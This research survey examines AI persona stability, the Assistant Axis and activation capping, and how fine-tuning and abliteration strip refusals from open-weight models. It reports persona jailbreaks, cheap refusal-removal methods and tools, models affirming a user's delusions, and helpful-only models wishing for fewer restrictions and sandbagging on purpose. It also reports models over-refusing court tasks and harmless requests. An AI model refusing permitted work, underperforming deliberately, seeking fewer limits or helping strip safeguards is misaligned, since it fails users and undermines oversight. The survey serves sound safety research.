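# Persona stability in closed AI models when open-weight models can be given a new character

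## What is persona stability, and why might it do little against misuse?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of learned numbers it uses to predict what comes next. Developers set these numbers in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of writing, and so picks up how all sorts of people and invented characters talk. During post-training, the developer uses curated conversations, ratings of answers and written principles to train the model to answer, by default, as one character, a helpful AI assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to picking one character out of a huge cast and putting it centre stage, and concedes that even the people who shape the character do not fully know who it is. Researchers use the word "persona" for the character a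 model presents and acts from.

A finished model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its input text and activations change. The input usually includes a system prompt, a block of instructions that whoever sets up a service places before the user's messages. A bank might use one to keep its chatbot on the subject of banking. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes on the way from input to output, and they differ with every word. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can read the activations midway, and can also add to them or reduce them. Researchers use the term steering for these changes, which shift the model's behaviour without altering its weights.

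Which of these things someone can do depends on whether they have the weights. The operator of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers can send messages, and often a system prompt, and get text back, but they cannot access the activations or the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and then write its prompts, change its activations or train it further, just as its maker can. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

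Access to a model's activations can matter a good deal. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compares two ways of giving the same persona to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. When a system prompt described one particular persona, harmful requests got through 3.8% of the time. When the same persona was induced by steering the model's activations, at a strength matched to the prompt's, they got through 81.8% of the time. Steering was not more dangerous for every persona compared, but a tester with access only to text would have judged this one safe.

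### Staying in character and refusing

Persona stability is how well a model keeps its trained persona under pressure, in long conversations and in long tasks. Persona drift is the gradual loss of that persona. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines it as a tendency to move away from the personality that the provider specified over the course of an interaction. Drift can happen without anyone intending it, whereas a persona swap is a deliberate change to the weights that gives the model a different character.

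Refusal is narrower than persona stability and means only that the model declines a request. A model can refuse after losing its usual persona or comply while keeping it, so a refusal doesn't prove that the persona has held, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose a user asks how to get a forged passport. A model with a steady persona refuses in character when it declines in its usual courteous voice and explains how to replace a lost passport. If the user first persuades the model to play a crooked dealer in secrets, it may adopt the dealer's voice and backstory but still decline, which is a refusal outside its usual character. The model may also comply in character, listing the steps for obtaining the forgery in its ordinary friendly and organised manner, so that its tone doesn't reveal the change from refusing to complying.

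(The remaining combination, complying out of character, is what most role-play attacks aim for.)

Characters overlap more than the example suggests. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, into thousands of separate features and tracked which ones were active when the model answered as itself, played an assigned role or wrote a story. At the middle of the three layers they examined, 44 of the features that survived their filtering were present in both the default assistant and role-play, while only 7 were present in both the default assistant and story-writing. The model still has much of the assistant in it when it plays a janitor or a dog, two of the roles they tested. Being "in character" is therefore a matter of degree, which suggests that one could measure it on a scale.

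### The Assistant Axis

The best-developed scale so far comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers worked on three open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion weights), Alibaba's Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion). They couldn't use closed models because the method needs access to a model's activations.

They began with a list of 275 roles, from editor and consultant to oracle, ghost and leviathan. For each role, they combined five system prompts telling the model to play it with 240 questions that different characters ought to answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model graded each answer as fully playing the role, playing it while still admitting to being an AI, or not playing it at all. They discarded the answers that didn't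 play the role and averaged the activations over the rest, separately for full and partial role-play. Each average is a point, or vector, in the model's activation space. A role could therefore have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", and the 275 roles yielded between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model. Answers to the same questions without an assigned role gave a vector for the default assistant.

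The researchers then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures were at the other. The ordering of roles along this direction correlated at above 0.92 between any two of the models. The default assistant was almost at one end. On a scale where the two outermost roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearest end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 in the next nine directions along which the roles differed most.

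For their experiments Lu and colleagues used a simpler construction that points much the same way:

Assistant Axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the fully role-playing role vectors)

Projecting an answer's activations onto this axis gives a single number. A high number means that the model is operating much as it does in its default persona, and a low number means that some other character has taken over. Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When pushed towards the assistant end, models that had only been through pre-training completed sentences about their purpose more as therapists and consultants would, and less as religious figures would.

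The team also tested whether the axis controls behaviour, since a measure that only correlates with behaviour would be of limited use. They used persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that try to get harmful help by casting the model as someone who would give it. From an existing collection, they took 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a question, covering 44 kinds of harm. With the persona prompt, between 65.3% and 88.5% of answers were harmful, depending on the model. Without one, similar questions produced harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time.

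Steering the activations towards the assistant end significantly reduced the share of harmful responses. The steered models usually avoided harmful answers without refusing outright. For example, when Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, it recommended vandalism without steering and boycotts with it. Steering away from the assistant end made the jailbreaks slightly more successful, until the output degraded.

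Distance from the assistant end of the axis is only a rough guide to how likely a model is to give harmful answers. The team had Qwen answer one harmless question in a role and then gave it a harmful request, using 2,750 openings and 440 requests. Position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers, at between 0.39 and 0.52. Angels and demons lay about equally far from the assistant end, but the demons complied with harmful requests more often. Near the assistant end, harmful answers were very rare.

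### Drift that nobody asked for

In the next experiment, three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played ordinary users with a backstory and a topic, rather than attackers. They talked with each of the three target models for up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The target models stayed in the assistant's range when helping with coding, and mostly stayed there when helping with writing. They moved well outside it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, whichever model played the user.

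The user's latest message mattered most. Its content predicted where the model's next answer would fall on the axis, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but was a poor predictor of how far that answer would move from the previous one. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation brought the model back, while emotional disclosure, demands that it describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice made it drift. So drift in these models looks more like a response to repeated messages of the same kind than a gradual weakening of the persona.

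The transcripts show why this is a concern. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was concerned. Qwen, which had hedged at first, told the user that they were not losing touch with reality and were a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In another, Llama came to claim a special bond with a distressed user, and when the user spoke of leaving the world behind, it endorsed the idea. Neither conversation involved a jailbreak. Both were simulated and hand-picked, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

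### Capping, and who gets to apply it

Constant steering towards the assistant end risks making a model worse at its job. Lu and colleagues therefore tried a lighter intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the model leaves its normal range. At each chosen layer it applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis. τ is the lowest position allowed, so the "cap" is a lower limit. If τ is 10 and the position is 12, the minimum in the formula is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, and the rule adds three units of v to bring the position up to 10.

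The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded across the assistant's and the roles' answers, roughly the ordinary assistant's position. After trying many combinations of layers, they chose 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each network. These settings reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% (Anthropic's own summary gives roughly 50%), with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team reported no capping results for Gemma. When the troubling conversations were replayed with the same user messages, the capped Qwen hedged about its consciousness, and the capped Llama recognised the signs of distress.

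Cutting jailbreak success by 60% is a good result for so slight an intervention, but only a partial one. If jailbreaks succeed 65% to 88% of the time without it, they would still succeed about 26% to 35% of the time with it. The 60% figure also comes from the best setting found in a search, so it is probably a little high.

More important for misuse, capping happens while the model runs and is not part of the weights that Alibaba and Meta published. The operator of a closed service could apply a cap to every conversation, and no customer could switch it off. Someone running the weights on their own machine can leave the cap out or steer the model in the opposite direction.

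### How far to trust the measure

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three models was a frontier model or was trained to reason step by step, and that a single straight line is unlikely to capture everything about a persona. Later work supports the last point in two ways.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the construction of the axis on Qwen in 31 languages, with a smaller set of roles and questions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the match with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate runs in English matched at 0.969. A cap calibrated in English would leave the model's ordinary behaviour alone in English but intervene in it in the other 30 languages. Even so, across nine languages, steering towards the assistant under a role-play jailbreak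 cut the rate of clear and useful help with harmful requests from 51.1% to 22.9%.

The second difficulty is that a model's manner can change in ways that its position on the axis doesn't reflect. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) stopped real coding sessions, some of them thousands of steps long, at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. This method needs no access to activations, so they could include closed models. Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 moved by at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answer was. Drift tended to appear early in a session and persist. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted strongly (1.20) and GPT-6 hardly at all (0.01).

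The overall amount of drift measured depends on the grader. Averaged over 57 sessions, the main grader put the gap at 0.165, but the averages of five graders ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so even the direction of the gap varied by grader. Ding and colleagues therefore give more weight to the ranking of models and to measures that need no grader. They also steered Qwen back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. This moved its activations back towards the assistant's position but did not make its answers more assistant-like.

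This need not contradict the finding that coding keeps models in character, because the two teams studied different things. A model that admits to a fondness for Python has changed its register, but it hasn't taken on a persona that helps with ransomware. The jailbreak results are more relevant to misuse because they measure harmful help directly. They show that, in the open models that researchers have tested, holding the default persona in place makes role-play attacks considerably less successful, provided that the person running the model wants to keep that persona.

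### The argument in four steps

The case against persona stability as a defence starts from a determined misuser's not wanting the model to keep its persona. A determined misuser is someone with a harmful aim who will use time, money or skill to get round a refusal.

1. Someone who holds a model's weights can change its character cheaply.
2. A determined misuser can get hold of weights that are good enough for the purpose.
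3. The stability of a closed model's persona therefore does not stop that person, who can do the work on another model.
4. The value of persona stability therefore lies in closed services, with users who mean no harm, and in what a model does when it operates on its own.

Each step rests on facts that could turn out otherwise.

The claim that changes are cheap covers two operations. Someone who holds the weights may only want to remove the refusals, for instance through abliteration, an edit to the weights that suppresses refusal without ordinary further training. Or they may want a whole new personality, which requires character training from a written description. This step of the argument would fail if released models kept their safety training despite serious attempts to remove it by people with real budgets and a free choice of method, or if removal were shown to reliably ruin the model's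 competence. Showing that a new personality is expensive would not be enough, since a misuser loses nothing if the model complies in its original character.

The claim about access depends largely on what "good enough" means. A model that can write a passable scam email may be no help in finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software. The relevant measure is uplift, the amount a model adds to what the person could have done without it. The claim would fail for any harmful task on which the best closed models gave real uplift and the best open-weight ones, with their refusals removed, gave little, for as long as that gap lasted. If records of misuse showed that skilled offenders kept returning to closed services despite refusals and bans, that would suggest they found the open alternatives worse, or too much trouble to run.

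Even if both of those claims are true, the conclusion about closed models also assumes that a misuser will switch to an open-weight model and lose little by doing so. Evidence that people gave up after a refusal would count against this assumption, as would cases in which trying the closed model delayed them by weeks or brought them to the operator's attention. But the model's persona would have to be responsible for these outcomes, since a closed service also filters its inputs and outputs and can suspend accounts.

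The last step of the argument needs its own evidence, because the failure of persona stability against one group of people does not show that it works for everyone else. Experiments would undercut this step if they found that a steadier persona made no difference to distressed or deluded users, or to how models behave on long unsupervised tasks. Evidence that simpler measures, such as filters or limits on what a model may access, achieved the same results would also undercut it. Stability also preserves whatever character post-training produced, so if that character has a serious fault, a more stable persona will show it more consistently.

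## How can someone who holds the weights remove a model's refusals?

Post-training can teach a model to refuse requests about forged passports or malicious software, but it doesn't erase what the model has already learned about them. Someone who holds the weights can therefore remove the tendency to refuse and leave that knowledge intact.

Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of compliance. They can also use abliteration, which finds a pattern in the activations that accompanies refusing and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. Both methods change the weights themselves, so anyone who receives a copy of the altered model can make harmful requests without needing a jailbreak.

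### Training the habit away

Companies fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a support chatbot about their products. They supply prompts paired with the answers they want, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The process works the same way when the prompts are harmful requests and the answers comply with them.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can remove many of a model's refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service, on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. They then tested each model on 330 other requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The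 share of answers graded 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. For Llama, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

A second set of ten examples removed the refusals through a crude persona swap, without any harmful content. It trained the models to take on the identity of a completely obedient agent and to agree readily to innocent tasks. The share of answers given the worst grade rose from zero to as much as 72.1% for Llama and 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Describing the same identity in a system prompt, without the training, did not defeat either model's safeguards.

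The researchers also fine-tuned both models on public collections of everyday instructions and answers, as a well-meaning customer might. Depending on the collection, Llama's share of worst-graded answers rose from under 1% to between 12.1% and 18.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from about 5% to between 23.9% and 31.8%. These increases were much smaller than those from deliberate attempts to remove refusals, but they were unintended. The researchers suggest that new training may partly undo a model's safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless.

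Although training could also remove GPT-3.5's refusals, OpenAI ran that training on its own machines, so it could inspect the customer's examples or add its own. When the researchers mixed 100 safety examples into a set of 100 harmful ones, the share of worst-graded answers after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Nobody can impose this mixture on someone training Llama on their own computer.

Larger models were no harder to change. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned what was then Meta's largest open-weight chat model, with 70 billion weights. They left the original weights frozen and trained a small set of extra numbers that modify the effect of those weights. Generating the training examples and renting one GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, cost less than $200 in total. In their main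 test, the original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused 5. The altered model scored about one point higher than the original on two tests of general ability.

Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and in the main test a person also read the answers. This is good evidence that the model had stopped refusing, but it doesn't establish that the answers would have helped anyone do harm, which is a separate question for every result in this field.

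Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a little training can remove a model's refusals because they are shallow, meaning that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version that had only been through pre-training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had learned from its training text that detailed help rarely follows an apology for not helping. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words likely.

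Conversely, when the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. They also tracked a model while fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. Before training, 1.5% of its answers were harmful. That rose to 76.4% after four updates to the weights and 87.9% after six, with the biggest changes in the first few words of the answers.

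This explains the early results well, though the evidence comes from models with about seven billion weights. The finding also reflects how developers trained those models, since the same paper shows that a different kind of safety training can make refusals go deeper.

### Cutting out one direction

Abliteration grew out of research into what happens inside a model when it refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space, like the Assistant Axis, but it contrasts the requests a model receives rather than the characters it plays.

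A toy example shows what removing a direction means. Suppose that an activation consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, the first recording what the request is about and the second how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. A request for a forged passport might give h = (4, 3). The refusal direction is then r = (0, 1), one unit along the second number, and removing it means applying the rule

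h ← h − ⟨h, r⟩ r

As in the formula for activation capping, ⟨h, r⟩ is the position of h along the refusal direction r. Here it is 3, so subtracting 3r leaves (4, 0). This removes the component that leads to refusal and keeps all the information about the passport. The activation for a soup recipe request might go from (5, 0.1) to (5, 0), which barely changes it. Most of the model's everyday behaviour survives because activations for harmless requests have only a small component along the refusal direction.

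The edit can unintentionally weaken other traits, because their directions may partly overlap with the refusal direction. Suppose that wariness of false claims lies along t = (0.8, 0.6). Before the edit, the position of (4, 3) along t is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5. The edit changes (4, 3) to (4, 0), whose position along t is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so some of the wariness is lost. When activations have thousands of numbers, two directions picked at random are almost at right angles, so removing one barely affects the other. The traits most likely to be weakened are those closely related to refusing.

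Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 open-weight chat models they tested, the largest with 72 billion weights. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, asked for the physical benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the models need the direction to refuse and that adding it is enough to produce a refusal.

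They also showed that a single edit to the weights gives exactly the same result as doing the subtraction each time the model runs. The edited model can be copied like any other file. The edit requires no examples of harmful answers and no further training, and for a model with 70 billion weights the computing cost less than $5.

How well the edit worked depended on the model and its system prompt. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers 78.0% to 84.3% of the time. The edited Llama 2 models did so 4.4% to 22.6% of the time with Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and 61.0% to 79.9% of the time without it. A person running the model at home decides whether to include the prompt, so the higher figures are the relevant ones for misuse.

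The researchers call their work an existence proof and concede that they don't know what the direction means. It might represent something like "harm" or "danger", which then leads the model to refuse. Their early checks suggested that the edit did not change a model's personality, but confirming this would take closer study than they gave it.

### What the edit does to a model

Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use AI models on the court's own machines to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add unrequested warnings. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test of 5,200 such tasks from the court's published rulings. They tried abliteration as a remedy, using Llama 3.3 with 70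 billion weights.

For the court's purposes it worked. Refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, and the quality of translations dropped by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The team then checked what else had changed:

| Test | Before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.3 | −0.7 |
| Common-sense completion (HellaSwag) | 87.9 | −0.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 92.0 | +0.5 |
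| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 71.5 | −7.1 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench) | 14.5 | +41.0 |

Wuhrmann and colleagues' abliteration edit raised the success rate of harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%, while three general measures of ability moved by less than a point. They had tuned the edit on passages from criminal cases and weren't trying to maximise compliance with harmful requests. A different stripped version of the same model, made and published by someone else, reached 82.5%. The 55.5% is therefore better read as the result of one careful edit than as a limit on what abliteration can do.

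The clearest loss in performance is on TruthfulQA. Arditi and colleagues had found smaller drops, of 1.0 to 3.5 points, in the largest model of each of their five families. They point out that the test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects a model might refuse to discuss. This fits the toy example, in which the edit also weakened a trait whose direction partly overlapped with the refusal direction. The lower score gives little reason to think that a model stripped of its refusals would be generally unreliable, and a misuser who wants working code or a persuasive letter might never notice the difference.

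General benchmarks can't show whether a model is good at the harmful task itself. Removing refusals gives a user access to the abilities a model already has but doesn't add new ones, so a model that has stopped refusing may still lack the skill. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites one experiment in which removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

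### One direction or several?

Researchers have disputed the idea that a single direction governs refusal ever since Arditi and colleagues proposed it, partly because it combines two claims. The first is that removing one direction is enough to stop refusals, and the second is that refusal is one thing inside the model. Later experiments mostly support the first claim for safety refusals but count against the second.

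In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues searched for concept cones, which are sets of directions that all control refusal. The simplest is a two-dimensional wedge, made up of two directions at right angles and every mixture of them. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and checked each cone by trying 256 directions from inside it. On this evidence, the direction that Arditi and colleagues found is one of many that would have worked.

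Refusing may also be separate from recognising harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found one direction for how harmful a request is and another for whether the model refuses. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. If the same is true of models stripped of their refusals, they may comply with requests they still represent as harmful.

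Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as when they lack information or when a question is incomplete or assumes they have a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, most pairs in Google's Gemma 2 scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, though the manner of refusal varied from citing a policy to asking for missing details. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that the reasons given for refusing mentioned not knowing more after the direction for refusals due to ignorance was added, and safety more after the safety direction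 was added.

Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more sharply. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal much more broadly.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, counted the directions needed to control refusal by adding them one at a time until extra ones stopped helping. A single direction was enough for safety refusals, and several quite different directions worked about equally well. When the researchers instructed the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions together didn't reliably control its refusals. The study was small, with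 two models of three and eight billion weights and 50 prompts in each test, but its result for safety refusals agrees with the larger body of work.

A misuser wants to remove only the safety refusals, and removing a single direction works best on those. The model may still admit to not knowing something, but that doesn't matter to the misuser. The number of directions involved matters more to developers, because protecting one known direction would do little good if others can take its place. Developers also can't count on newer models being more resistant, since Young found that removal had not become uniformly harder on recent releases.

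### Minutes of work, millions of downloads

Removing refusals has always cost little compared with building a model, and the cost fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the computing time at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. In its experiments, ordinary fine-tuning removed refusals from the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. A newer method took 30 minutes. The smaller version, with eight billion weights, took half an hour on a free online service. A year earlier, Lermen and colleagues had a budget of under $200 for a model of 70 billion weights, roughly 80 times as much, although that figure also covered making the training examples.

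By May 2026, money was no longer much of an obstacle to removing a model's refusals, but skill still was. That month the Financial Times tested how much skill was needed, in an article that also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Its reporters used Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration, to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. The article describes particular answers but gives no overall success rate, so it is better evidence that the removal was easy than that it was complete.

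WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from the same month, quotes Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety. He said that the work once took a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. His company benefits if the problem sounds serious, but the newspaper's test supports his claim that the work no longer takes an expert. But Lermen and colleagues note that a model with 70 billion weights needs at least 35 gigabytes of GPU memory even when heavily compressed, so a cheap laptop can only handle much smaller and less capable models unless its owner rents a bigger machine.

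Many people don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because they can download a model that someone else has already modified. According to the WXXI News report, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures are his own, and he has campaigned for such models to remain available. The two model counts aren't directly comparable, because his covers models made with Heretic and the other covers abliterated models on Hugging Face.

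The number of downloads is a poor measure of how many people are involved, because one person can download many models, or the same model many times. It is an even worse measure of misuse. The Swiss court had a legitimate reason to want a model that doesn't refuse, and the WXXI News report mentions others, including computer security research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks. It also describes people using stripped models to make pornography, and a person in a chat room of Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. Nobody can say how common each use is, because the models run on users' own computers, where neither the developer nor the website that hosts the files can see what people ask.

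## Does a model without refusals have a new character?

Some models stay cheerful after abliteration stops them from refusing requests. In the WXXI News report from May 2026, Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, describes the "bubbly persona" of certain abliterated models, which call building a bomb a great idea. They still sound like ordinary chatbots, whose developers train them to be warm and encouraging.

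Hunter didn't say how many models behave this way, but his remark fits how the edit works, since the procedure isn't designed to change the model's manner, opinions or description of itself. Giving a model a different character takes more work, and the best-documented published method trains the model on thousands of examples.

### What survives abliteration

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study of models that comply with every request, gives a clear example of a model keeping its character after losing its refusals. Alibaba's Qwen models avoid or slant their answers on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive. In figures that the researchers posted under their article, the original Qwen3.5 refused about 21% of questions on such subjects and answered 72.5% in line with the party's views. The abliterated version, which had been edited to remove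 refusals, refused none of the questions, and 96.5% of its answers followed the party's views.

Abliteration does affect some habits related to refusing, such as withholding information without saying so. Wuhrmann and colleagues, who abliterated Llama 3.3 for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, also checked whether the model toned down its summaries of criminal rulings. A grader flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7% of the abliterated model's. When the team read some of the summaries, they found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the abliterated version kept.

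Less expected changes appeared in a task with nothing to refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models play the research director of an investment fund and predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week. The study compared Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with abliterated versions by a single maker, using identical prompts. Each model made five predictions for each share in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions across the four models. The original models never refused, so any difference had to be a side effect of the edit.

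The abliterated models were more optimistic. Abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often, though no version showed any skill at picking shares. Each model also had to write a sentence against its own decision. In these sentences, words expressing doubt fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, which suggests that abliteration didn't simply make both models bolder.

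The optimism result is the firmest of these because Fafuła registered that prediction in advance, whereas he finalised the list of doubt words only after the run. The study covers a single task in Polish, and Fafuła concedes that the shift might reflect general positivity unrelated to finance. That would fit Hunter's bubbly bomb-makers, although neither source establishes it. An abliterated model therefore makes slightly different decisions from the original, but a tilt towards optimism is far from a new persona.

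### Models trained to comply with everything

Removing refusals by further training tends to disturb the character more than abliteration does. Developers train helpful-only models to comply with every request, including harmful ones. AI companies use these models to test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, because they learn little if it refuses to answer. They can also use them to help train new models, since a model with firm values might resist helping to train a successor with different ones.

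*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, whose researchers worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic and others, tested five models without the usual refusals. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, and the abliterated Qwen3.5.

Jinx had changed the most. Its answers to eight harmless, open-ended questions often suggested dangerous or criminal acts, included wishes for world domination and occasionally cited imaginary instructions to ignore human laws and values. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could assist people better. The researchers consider this wish a natural generalisation of training against refusals, and a dangerous one in a highly capable model. The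 abliterated Qwen also showed some misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive behaviour that the user hadn't asked for.

In other ways, the old character remained. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests despite its training, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. When Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 complied and the user then questioned them about it, they often expressed regret and disowned the answer as inappropriate, so the training that made them comply had not changed the standards they professed.

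The models had not become purely obedient either. When a system prompt told them to refuse harmful requests, most helped anyway, though they could follow other system prompts. Most also supported users who expressed delusions. A model can apparently learn from anti-refusal training to go along with whatever the user says, even absurd claims.

In one test, models received a goal in their system prompt and then simple arithmetic problems, along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with the goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5. In its written reasoning, the ordinary version often identified the situation as a test and rejected it, whereas the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The difference may therefore reflect how readily each version accepted the scenario as much as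 how honest it was. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their originals, or less.

The researchers didn't know how most of these models had been trained, so they ran their own experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained each one on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then rewarded it for complying, and mixed in mathematics problems to preserve its abilities. These models showed the same faults as the others. They had some misalignment, which generally grew as training went on, and very often expressed regret when asked about their harmful answers. Training on the same amount of harmless data produced no serious misalignment, so the compliance examples were probably responsible.

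A reader's comment under the article suggests one reason why models differ so much. In a week of informal tests, the reader found that abliteration mostly preserved a model's other tendencies, though the models still refused at times. Training models to comply caused some misalignment, but much less when the sample answers gave plain instructions in a neutral style than when they sounded obedient or enthusiastic. The tests have not been formally reviewed, but if the results hold up, the tone of the training examples can change a model's character unintentionally.

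### How narrow training can shift a whole character

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in other fields in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of right answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme.

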